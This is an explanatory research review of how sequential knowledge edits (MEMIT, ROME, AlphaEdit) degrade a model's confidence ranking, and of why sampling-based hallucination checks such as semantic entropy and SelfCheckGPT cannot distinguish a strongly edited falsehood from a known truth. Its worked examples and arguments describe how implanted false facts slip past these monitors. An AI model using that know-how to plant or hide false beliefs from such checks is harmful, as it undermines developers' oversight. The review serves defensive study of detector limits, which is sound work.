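An edit that weakens other edits could also disturb the model's confidence in everything else. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested this for cases where a retrieved document contradicts what the model remembers and the model has to choose between them. Such conflicts can arise in many deployed systems, which retrieve documents relevant to a question and put them in the prompt.

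Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the unedited model knew confidently. Each fact came with four kinds of passage. One agreed with the model's memory, one gave a different answer as a genuine update, one stated a false answer plainly, and one backed a false answer with unsupported claims of authority. For a question q and passage c, the measure is a difference in log probabilities:

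M(q, c) = log P(alternative | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

Suppose a model has learned that the Louvre is in Paris, and a passage places it in Lyon. If the model gives Lyon a probability of 8% and Paris 2%, M is log(8/2), or about 1.4, and the model favors the passage's answer. If the probabilities were swapped, M would be about −1.4. The further M is from zero, the more confident the decision is.

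A system can use this margin to decide when to answer and when to abstain. A *risk-coverage curve* shows how well that works. To draw it, Anand sorted the decisions from most to least confident and calculated the error rate (the risk) among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100% (the coverage). The area under the curve is small when the errors are mostly among the least confident decisions.

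For example, suppose one of four decisions is wrong. If it is the least confident, the error rate is 0%, 0%, 0% and then 25% as coverage grows, for an average of 0.06. If it is the most confident, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, for an average of 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases. Multiplying every margin by the same positive number leaves the area unchanged because the order stays the same.

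| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Spread of margins, relative to unedited | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gently tuned LoRA | 62.75% | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT, batches of 100 | 60.50% | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 0.53 | 0.164 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and guessing scores 25%. The third column is for plainly false passages. MEMIT raised the area about 19 times as much as random changes of matched size did, with little loss on MMLU. Making the same edits in a different order gave a similar rise of 0.107.

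General damage of the kind random noise causes doesn't explain why MEMIT raised the area. Anand tested this by adding random noise at five strengths. The strongest cut MMLU to 37.25%, far below MEMIT's score, but raised the area by only 0.088, less than MEMIT did. Another control trained each edit towards a different fact's answer. At 100 edits, it reproduced the narrower spread of a more aggressive LoRA setting, so Anand dropped that setting from the main results. At 1,000 edits, the control destroyed the model, so it was no longer informative.

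The MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of 400 questions, so they are less precise than they look. LoRA's "unchanged" score means that the model got the same number of questions right. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text badly, rose from 9.8 to 29.0 with LoRA but only to 11.5 with MEMIT. The area can rise either because the model makes more errors or because it ranks them worse. Anand reports that the error rate in the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, about three times the rise in overall error, so ranking did get worse, at least in that comparison.

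A standard calibration test would have shown little of this. MEMIT's expected calibration error on MMLU rose from 0.296 to between 0.311 and 0.340, depending on the order of the edits, and random noise alone raised it to as much as 0.313.

The effect also appeared when the model had to answer freely. Anand gave it three retrieved documents for each question, one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy was 59% before editing and 45% after MEMIT. Real searches rarely return documents that conflict this evenly, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

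Most of the replications used LoRA, including those on zsRE and on a second model, Mistral (7B). The MEMIT result comes from only one model, because on Mistral the MEMIT edits reduced MMLU to 24.25%, no better than guessing. AlphaEdit on Qwen and the aggressive LoRA setting on Mistral collapsed in the same way. Edit success stayed at 100% in these runs and locality looked normal, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

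Anand describes these as published configurations, but estimated the summary of ordinary keys (C) from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which might have made the methods less stable. AlphaEdit's collapse also depended on the setup: it kept 51.75% on MMLU with a different order of edits, and 57.5% with what appears to be a batch size of 200.

After MEMIT, a developer could learn that the model had become less reliable, but the margins didn't help identify which answers had been damaged. Anand scored each measure by the chance that it would rank a fact the model got wrong in the retrieval test as riskier than one it got right, so guessing would score 0.5. For MEMIT, the margin after editing scored 0.513, worse than the model's confidence before editing (0.603). For the gentle LoRA, the margin scored 0.701.

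### What this could mean for a sampling-based check

Sampling-based checks, such as semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, flag an answer when a model's samples disagree by more than a set threshold. Developers would normally set that threshold by testing the unedited model on ordinary facts. If a long run of edits changes how confidence relates to correctness on those facts, the threshold may no longer suit the model. This is an inference, because Anand compared the probabilities of two fixed answers and did not measure disagreement among samples.

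The threshold could cause more false alarms if the model became less sure of things it still gets right, because its samples would disagree more. The check could also miss more errors if the model became surer of its mistakes, because its samples would then agree.

Missed errors seem the more likely problem. The narrower spread of margins might have little effect on sampling, because the margins were so large. In Anand's pilot, their standard deviation before editing was about 12. If MEMIT shrank a margin of 12 to 62% of its size, the new margin would be about 7.5. The odds would still be roughly 1,800 to 1, so ten samples would almost certainly agree. The higher error rate among the most confident decisions is more worrying, because samples agree in those cases and the check misses the errors.

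For the edited facts themselves, further edits could instead make the consistency check more effective. If confidence in a false edit fades as more edits follow, as in CaseEdit, the model's sampled answers about it should start to disagree, making it easier to catch. A single false edit in an otherwise unedited model would then be harder to catch than one of a thousand.

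## How do semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT score an answer?

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both compute scores from disagreement among sampled answers, without using an outside source. Semantic entropy gives each question one score, based on how the answers are spread across different meanings. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of one response, based on how well the other samples support that sentence.

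### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy because ordinary entropy treats every wording as a different answer. In the paper's example, a model names the capital of France as "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy, computed with natural logarithms, is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", ordinary entropy is still 0.94, although the model now gives Paris a total probability of 0.9. Semantic entropy adds the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy, so it is only 0.33.

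*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to full sentences and newer models. The model answers each question ten times at temperature 1. At each step, the sampler considers only the 50 most probable tokens and keeps the fewest of them needed to reach a total probability of 90% (*nucleus sampling*). The evaluators treat an eleventh answer, sampled at temperature 0.1, as the model's best answer and use only that one to measure accuracy.

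Two answers belong in the same group if each *entails* the other, meaning that anyone who accepts either one must accept the other. The question counts as part of each answer, so "Paris" can entail "The capital of France is Paris". A second model checks for entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its labels matched their own 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5. A new answer needs to match only the first member of a group to join it, which reduces the number of comparisons.

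Grouping can go wrong when answers differ in how much detail they give. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a digital television service launched. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. The same could happen with an edited fact. "Rome" entails "Italy" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but "Italy" doesn't entail "Rome", so a model that alternated between them would get a higher score even though its answers don't contradict each other.

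### From groups to a score

The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over all answers s in group c

Here x is the question, and P(s | x) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The method rescales these sums so that the groups found in the sample add up to one, and then computes their entropy:

SE(x) = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x)

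The score is zero if all ten answers share a meaning, and ln 10 (about 2.3) if all ten differ in meaning and are equally probable.

Kuhn and colleagues' original estimate, as printed, averages −ln P(Cᵢ | x) over the groups, which gives a rare group the same weight as a common one. With two groups at probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, that average is 1.52 nats, while the true entropy is 0.20. The 2024 formula avoids this problem by weighting each group by its probability.

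A second complication is length. Longer answers have lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so Farquhar and colleagues replace the product with their geometric mean. They say that this has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. The geometric mean can make a lopsided distribution much flatter. Suppose every token in a ten-token sentence is certain except the city, which is Rome with 95% probability and Paris with 5%. The geometric means are 99.5% and 74%. If each sentence counts once, rescaling these to sum to 100% gives 57% and 43%.

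The last step is to set a threshold. If an answer scores above it, the system flags the answer, declines to give it or looks for an answer elsewhere. Neither paper recommends a universal value. Farquhar and colleagues measure how accuracy improves as a system refuses more of the highest-scoring questions, and a developer can use the resulting curve to choose a threshold.

### The version that only counts samples

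Many commercial models return text without probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues propose *discrete* semantic entropy, which replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples:

P(Cᵢ | x) ≈ (number of samples in group i) / (number of samples)

If eight samples say Rome and two say Paris, the score is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.50 nats. This version needs no length correction, and Farquhar and colleagues found it performs about as well as the full one.

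Its weakness is that a small sample often misses rare answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared it with a probability-based estimate from 100 samples and found that the count-only score is too low, on average, at the usual ten. They borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once:

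estimated number of meanings = kn / (n − f)

where n is the number of samples, k is the number of meanings among them and f is the number of meanings that occur once. Nine answers of Rome and one of Paris give 2 × 10 / 9, or about 2.2 meanings. Ten answers of Rome give exactly 1, so this correction adds nothing when all the samples agree.

Token probabilities can give more information than counts. If a single sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, we know that all other meanings together have at most 0.05. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, built this constraint into a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy. Their estimate detected errors as well as the method of Farquhar and colleagues with 59% as many samples.

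### How well semantic entropy did in its first tests

Both papers report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5.

Kuhn and colleagues tested four models from the open OPT family. With the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the useful information on TriviaQA was in the number of different meanings. The best temperature was 0.5, because higher temperatures made the answers less accurate and lower ones made them less varied.

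The 2024 paper covers five datasets and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the results were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to paragraphs, using biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 had written. They had a language model split the text into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were false, and write six questions for each claim that it might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. They computed the count-only entropy of the answers to each question, including the original claim as an answer, and averaged it over the six questions to score the claim. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each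 claim was likely to be true. Sampling the whole paragraph again would have worked badly, because one version might discuss the person's family and another their career, and that difference doesn't indicate whether either version is right.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. When asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model might name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. Their tests count every wrong answer, including consistent ones, so they regard the AUROC figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. A strong false edit produces this kind of mistake.

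### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, wanted a check that would work on long responses from models that return only text. The model first writes a main response at temperature 0. It then answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the main response with every sample and averages the results:

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ x(i, n)

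Here N is the number of samples, and x(i, n) is 0 if sample n supports sentence i and 1 if it doesn't. A score near 1 suggests that the model made the sentence up. This is the formula for the prompting variant, one of five ways to make the comparison:

- In the prompting variant, a language model reads a sample and answers yes or no when asked whether it supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1, and anything else as 0.5.
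- The entailment variant uses a DeBERTa classifier, and x is the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence. It leaves out the "neutral" category and rescales the other two so that they add up to one.
- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. One system answers them twice, first from the main response and then from a sample, and the score rises with the share of answers that don't match.
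- The n-gram variant counts how often words or short sequences occur across the main response and all the samples. In its best form it uses single words, and a sentence's score depends on its rarest word.
- The BERTScore variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample by comparing embeddings, and subtracts the average similarity from 1.

The choice matters for an edited fact because "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" differ by only one word. A measure of overall similarity may treat them as near matches, whereas an entailment classifier should label them a contradiction. The prompting variant has a different weakness in long responses. If the main response gives the tower's location and a sample covers only its height, the judge should answer that the sample doesn't support the sentence, just as it would if the sample contradicted it.

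For test data, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing scores the share of sentences that are wrong, here about 73%:

| Method | Detecting inaccurate sentences | Detecting accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
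| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, single words | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The prompting variant's score of 93.4 looks less impressive beside a baseline of 73.0, but its scores for whole passages also correlated well with human ratings, at 0.78. Cutting the number of samples to four lowered that correlation only to 0.76. Manakul and colleagues suggest the entailment variant as the most practical, since it does nearly as well with much less computation.

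Errors in these passages were easier to detect because GPT-3 was inventing details about people it knew little about, and invented details tend to change between samples. The results therefore show that SelfCheckGPT catches that kind of error, but they provide little evidence about whether it catches errors that a model repeats.

### Recent comparisons

Both methods look weaker on newer models. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, giving all the sampling methods the same five samples per question. These are the AUROC figures for question answering, as percentages:

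| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Qwen3 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 72.9 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |

Perplexity depends only on the token probabilities of a single response. It beat both sampling methods on all four models with a fraction of the computation, though only narrowly on Llama 3.2. Which sampling method does better depends on the task. On mathematics problems with Llama 3.1, the entailment variant of SelfCheckGPT scored 81.0 while semantic entropy scored 50.9, close to guessing, but on code semantic entropy led by 66.6 to 55.4.

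Differences in testing may partly explain the fall from 79% to around 60%, so it doesn't show that semantic entropy stopped working. Li and colleagues took five samples instead of ten, and their question-answering average includes multiple-choice questions and questions that come with a passage containing the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had removed such passages because models given them made too few errors to study. Longer answers may also contribute. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue that the method becomes less effective as newer models write longer sentences, because it ignores how similar the answers are within a group and how far apart the groups are.

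*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that semantic entropy gave higher scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, although higher scores are meant to indicate errors. However, the test used only 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and it pooled subject areas whose error rates differed up to 37-fold, which may have distorted the result.

A larger concern for long responses is that an early error can make later ones look more certain. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it, in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, although they were nearly four times as numerous. Once the first false claim is in the text, the model continues from it, and its samples agree more.

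### A worked example

Suppose that a model places the Louvre in Paris with a probability of 0.95 and in Lyon with 0.05. Someone then makes a strong edit, after which the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome with 0.95 and in Paris with 0.05. A weak edit instead leaves Rome at 0.6, Paris at 0.3 and Lyon at 0.1. All of these numbers are invented, and each answer is a single token. The semantic entropies are:

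strong edit: −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.049 + 0.150 ≈ 0.20

weak edit: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90

For SelfCheckGPT, the main response is the most probable answer, which is Rome after either edit. If a sample scores 1 when it contradicts that answer and 0 when it agrees, the average score is the total probability of all other answers.

| | True fact | Strong false edit | Weak false edit |
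|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Average SelfCheckGPT score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Chance that ten samples all agree | 60% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Average count-only entropy, ten samples | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Chance of a count-only entropy above 0.6 | 1% | 1% | 88% |

With a threshold of 0.6 nats, the count-only check would flag the weak edit almost nine times in ten. It would flag the strong edit and the true fact equally often, about once in a hundred times. The scores depend on the strength of the edit, not on whether the answer is true. The count-only averages are also below the exact entropies in every column, which is the underestimate that McCabe and colleagues describe.

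SelfCheckGPT can even rate the false answer as more reliable than the true one, because it scores a particular response. If a system sampled its main response at temperature 1 instead of 0, the strongly edited model would answer "Paris" about one time in twenty. On average, nineteen out of twenty further samples would contradict that answer and give it a score of 0.95, so the check would flag the true answer, though it would pass the false one. Semantic entropy scores the question, so it would be 0.20 whichever answer the user had received.

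Sampling settings can hide the remaining disagreement. At a temperature of 0.5, which Kuhn and colleagues found best, semantic entropy falls to 0.02 nats after the strong edit and 0.59 after the weak one. The chance that ten samples agree after the strong edit rises to 97%. Nucleus sampling can hide the disagreement completely. With the 90% cut-off that Farquhar and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used, the sampler discards "Paris" after the strong edit because "Rome", at 95%, already exceeds the cut-off. Every sample is then "Rome", and both scores are exactly zero however many samples the developer takes. After the weak edit, the sampler discards only "Lyon", leaving "Rome" at 67% and "Paris" at 33%, with an entropy of 0.64.

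ROME usually lifts the edit target above that 90% cut-off on the edit prompt but not on paraphrases, so the same false fact could score zero in one wording and be flagged in another.

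## Why can these checks not tell an edited falsehood from a known truth?

In the worked example, the true fact and the strong false edit got the same semantic entropy because the model gave each answer a probability of 0.95. Different numbers would not have separated them, and neither would another check of the same kind. The argument has four steps:

1. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT calculate their scores from a model's sampled answers, sometimes along with the probabilities of those answers.
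2. An edit changes the weights, so all the samples come from the edited model.
3. If the edited model is as sure of a false answer to one question as it is of a true answer to another, its samples agree about equally often on both.
4. Both answers therefore get about the same score, and no threshold will reliably flag one without flagging the other.

A limited search found no published experiment that runs either check on facts edited with ROME or MEMIT, so this conclusion is a deduction. It can fail at the third step, depending on how strong the edit is, how the user words the question and how long the answer is.

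### What the score leaves out

Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. Manakul and colleagues note, in explaining the n-gram variant of SelfCheckGPT, that a simple model built from enough samples would converge to the language model that generated them. After an edit, that is the edited model, so extra samples give a better estimate of how likely it is to give the false answer, but no information about whether the answer is false.

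Bayes' rule gives the same result:

odds of edited to true, given the score = odds before the check × P(score | edited) / P(score | true)

If edited falsehoods and known truths are equally firm, the last ratio is 1 and the score does not change the odds. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are true, 190 are confabulations and 10 come from false edits. A check flags 80% of the confabulations and 5% of the firm answers, whether true or edited. On average, 760 true answers, 38 confabulations and 9.5 edited falsehoods pass. The check removes most of the errors, but edited falsehoods rise from 5% of all errors to 20% of those that remain. An answer that passes is slightly more likely to be an edited falsehood than an unchecked answer is (1.2% against 1%).

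The ratio might not be exactly 1, and it could favour the falsehood. In Gupta and colleagues' early-stopping experiment, Llama 3 gave edited facts an average probability of 99% and facts it had already learned 49%. If samples showed the same difference, a check would rate the known truths as riskier. The difference probably carries over only in part, since some of the remaining 51% must go to other wordings of the same true answer, which semantic entropy would group together.

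Chakrabarti makes a more general version of the argument, using a stronger model as a reference. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between the two models is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the probability from the model under test and p_O is the probability from the reference. Averaged over the tokens that the first model might produce, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

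E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ]

The model's own entropy contributes to the first part, but neither part can be calculated without p_O. Sampling-based checks use only p_M.

In the Eiffel Tower example, the edited model can have the same entropy on two questions even though it departs much further from a reference model on one of them. Suppose the reference model gives Rome a probability of 0.1% and Paris the rest for the tower's location, and gives Paris 98% and Lyon 2% for the Louvre's. The edited model's entropy is 0.20 nats on both questions, but its KL divergence from the reference is about 6.4 nats for the tower and 0.02 nats for the Louvre.

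Both checks can use a second language model to compare answers, which complicates the first step of the argument because that model has knowledge of its own. In SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant, the judge decides whether a sample supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. A judge that ignored this distinction might reject "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" even when every sample supports it. The choice of judge affects the results, since GPT-3 and ChatGPT disagreed on 18% of the 7,632 comparisons that Manakul and colleagues gave to both. But a judge that used its own knowledge to catch an edit would be fact-checking, and the agreement among samples would have contributed nothing.

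### What the designers say about consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues, who designed semantic entropy, separate confabulations from cases in which a model is consistently wrong because it learned from bad data, such as common misconceptions. They write in their paper that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Their blog post about the paper lists errors that semantic entropy won't catch, beginning with those of a model "trained into an incorrect style of reasoning or set of facts". An edit isn't ordinary training, but it has the same effect on one fact. The post recommends the method for ruling out careless errors, and a false answer that someone wrote into the weights isn't careless in that sense. Farquhar also told the University of Oxford that the most dangerous AI failures are the confident and systematic ones.

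SelfCheckGPT relies on the premise that when a model knows about something, "sampled responses are likely to be similar and contain consistent facts", while samples of a made-up fact tend to diverge. An edit makes the samples similar without making them true. The premise implies this limit, but Manakul and colleagues don't discuss consistent errors among the method's limitations, which are mainly the computation it needs, its scoring of whole sentences and its test on passages mostly about people.

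One of their experiments shows how well the premise held for GPT-3. They replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of each subject's real Wikipedia article and ran the same comparisons. With the prompting variant, the score for finding inaccurate sentences was almost the same with Wikipedia (93.6) as with samples (93.4), although Wikipedia was clearly better for finding accurate ones (73.1 against 67.1). The samples were a good substitute for a reference because GPT-3 rarely repeated its inventions. For a strongly edited fact, Wikipedia would contradict the sentence about Rome, while the samples would support it.

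*SAC3* (2023), which proposes a different consistency check, describes a model's agreement with itself as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for establishing that a statement is true. An edited falsehood shows why agreement is not sufficient, since the model's answers are consistent but wrong.

Researchers now use the word "confabulation" in two opposite senses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for a confident error that remains wrong under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting tried, and calls the error a "semantic illusion" if any of these produces the right answer. In the 2024 paper, which Yarin Gal also co-wrote, a confabulation is an error that changes when someone asks the same question again.

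A false edit is not a confabulation in the older sense if its samples agree. Whether it is one in the newer sense depends on how well the edit carries over to other wordings. Kim and colleagues find that about ten rewordings are enough for stable labels. ROME edits in Llama 3 fail on about three in ten rewordings, so many of them would probably fail at least once in ten and count as semantic illusions.

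Kim and colleagues also retested 14 recent methods for detecting or correcting errors. The detectors flagged responses that express doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe", more often than confident errors. They may therefore miss edited facts, since an edited model normally states the new answer without hedging.

### When a check would flag an edit

An edited answer passes the check only if the edit is strong. With the threshold of 0.6 nats from the worked example, the answer needs a probability above about 71% if all the remaining probability goes to one other answer. If the remainder is spread evenly over three other answers, it needs about 85%, because more alternatives mean more entropy. Reddy and Kuo found that even a single AlphaEdit edit often leaves some probability on the old answer and scatters the remainder over the wrong options. A check could catch such weak edits, although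 the multiple-choice test they used makes edits look weaker than free answers might.

The wording of the question also matters. After a ROME edit, the new answer has a probability close to 1 on the edit prompt but a lower average probability on paraphrases. That average combines paraphrases where the edit works, others where the old answer returns, and others where the probability is split between the two answers. A sampling-based check can expose the false edit only in the last group. If the old answer returns in full, the check passes it, which does no harm because the old answer is true.

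The version of semantic entropy for paragraphs has a slightly better chance, because it turns each claim into six new questions and so tests several wordings. But the score it gives to a flat contradiction is surprisingly low. Suppose that the claim is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and that the model's three fresh answers to one question are all "Paris". Counting the original claim, the split is three to one, and the entropy is

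−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.56

If all four answers had differed, the entropy would have been ln 4, or 1.39. The formula measures how scattered the answers are, so a claim that the model unanimously contradicts scores less than half as much as one for which its answers all differ. If the edit failed on two of the six questions and held on the other four, the average would be only 0.19.

Long answers give a check more statements to compare. An edited model can name the edit target and then contradict it, as in the Klay Thompson example. If some samples contradict themselves and others don't, both methods should give a higher score. The model also has to invent details to fit the false fact, such as which Roman buildings stand near the tower, and these may differ between samples. SelfCheckGPT would then flag the sentences about the neighbouring buildings and pass the one that puts the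 tower in Rome. A careful reader might suspect the whole passage, but a system that removes only the flagged sentences would leave the edited fact in place.

### Confident errors in unedited models

Unedited models also give wrong answers that pass these checks. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes confidently on questions it can otherwise answer correctly. They used questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions to test Gemma 2 (27B) and both the base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral (7B), Llama 3.1 (8B) and Gemma 2 (9B).

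They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer once with greedy decoding and in all five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They then asked the question again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob are preparing for a test, and the text contains spelling mistakes. These introductions made the models get some known answers wrong.

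Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1. For each measure, they chose the threshold t that minimised

(errors with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t)

using equal numbers of errors and correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold. For base Mistral with the child's introduction, the threshold was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. In the instruction-trained version, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

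Some cases look much like a strong edit. Instruction-trained Mistral could correctly name Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the child's introduction it named J.K. Rowling instead, with a probability of 0.99. The semantic entropy was zero, apart from a rounding error, so a check based on it would have passed the answer at any threshold.

Semantic entropy can be zero even when the first-token probability is modest. Base Llama named Miley Cyrus as the writer of "The Climb" with a first-token probability of only 0.42, but semantic entropy was zero. Presumably the other likely first tokens led to the same answer in different words. The entailment model may also have grouped different answers by mistake. Farquhar and colleagues saw this when their model treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about encephalitis.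 An edited answer with a low probability on a paraphrase could therefore still pass a semantic entropy check.

The overall share of 10% to 40% is less impressive than it sounds. When the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, even the best threshold misclassifies some errors as correct. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be correct. Among the paper's six published examples, "Molly Parker" is marked wrong as the mother in *Lost in Space*, though she played the part in the 2018 series, and "species richness" is marked wrong as the term for the number of species in an area.

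Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the work with more natural prompts. They wrote 56, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be factual, and human annotators judged them to be neutral. Even a request for accuracy could cause a mistake. After one, Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The table gives the share of errors on known facts that the models made with high certainty, for four of the models:

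| Model | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | TriviaQA, first-token probability | Natural Questions, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, first-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B), base | 11.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 39.6% |
| Mistral (7B), instruction-trained | 22.8% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), instruction-trained | 14.9% | 27.4% | 19.7% | 30.1% |
| Gemma 2 (9B), instruction-trained | 20.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% | 28.7% |

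Across all the models, the measures missed between 9% and 43% of these errors. Semantic entropy usually missed fewer than first-token probability did, but it still missed between a tenth and a third.

These figures are shares of errors, and errors on known facts were uncommon. With the natural prompts, base Mistral gave wrong answers to about 9% of the Natural Questions items whose answers it knew. If a fifth of those errors were confident by semantic entropy, confident errors affected roughly 2% of the facts it knew. On TriviaQA, the figure was about 0.6%.

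Simhi and colleagues also found that different groups of prompts produced sets of confident errors that overlapped more than chance would predict. For instruction-trained Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, two such sets shared an average of 25% of their combined members, compared with 10% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

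Chakrabarti's comparison of first and later false claims in long answers relied on a language model with web search to label the claims. These are the average semantic entropies:

| Model | First false claim | Later false claims | Number of first claims | Number of later claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
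| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

A check with a fixed threshold would probably miss more of the later claims, because they score lower. It is unclear how many more, because these scores are averages and Chakrabarti did not set a threshold. The comparison also leaves out true claims. If their semantic entropy fell by as much over the course of an answer, the check might still rank true and false claims as well late in the answer as early on.

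The comparison with editing is only partial. In a long answer, the false premise is in the text, so deleting the sentence removes it. An edit puts the premise in the weights, where it influences the first claim as well as the later ones. By analogy, an edited fact should look more like a later claim from the start, but nobody appears to have measured this.

### How natural errors differ from edited ones

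The errors in both papers by Simhi and colleagues come from the wording of the prompt. The model answers correctly when someone asks the question plainly, so removing the introduction fixes the error. A ROME edit, by contrast, is strongest when the user asks the plain question that the editor used.

By Simhi and colleagues' test, an edited model no longer knows the old answer, because it would fail to give it in all six attempts. A false edit would therefore belong with the confident errors that a model makes without knowing the truth. Simhi and colleagues suggest that such errors may come from memorising incorrect information, which is roughly what a false edit makes a model do. They excluded these errors because they wanted to study ones that ignorance could not explain. A false edit doesn't fit this group perfectly, since Xie and colleagues found that the old answer can return when the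 prompt mentions it.

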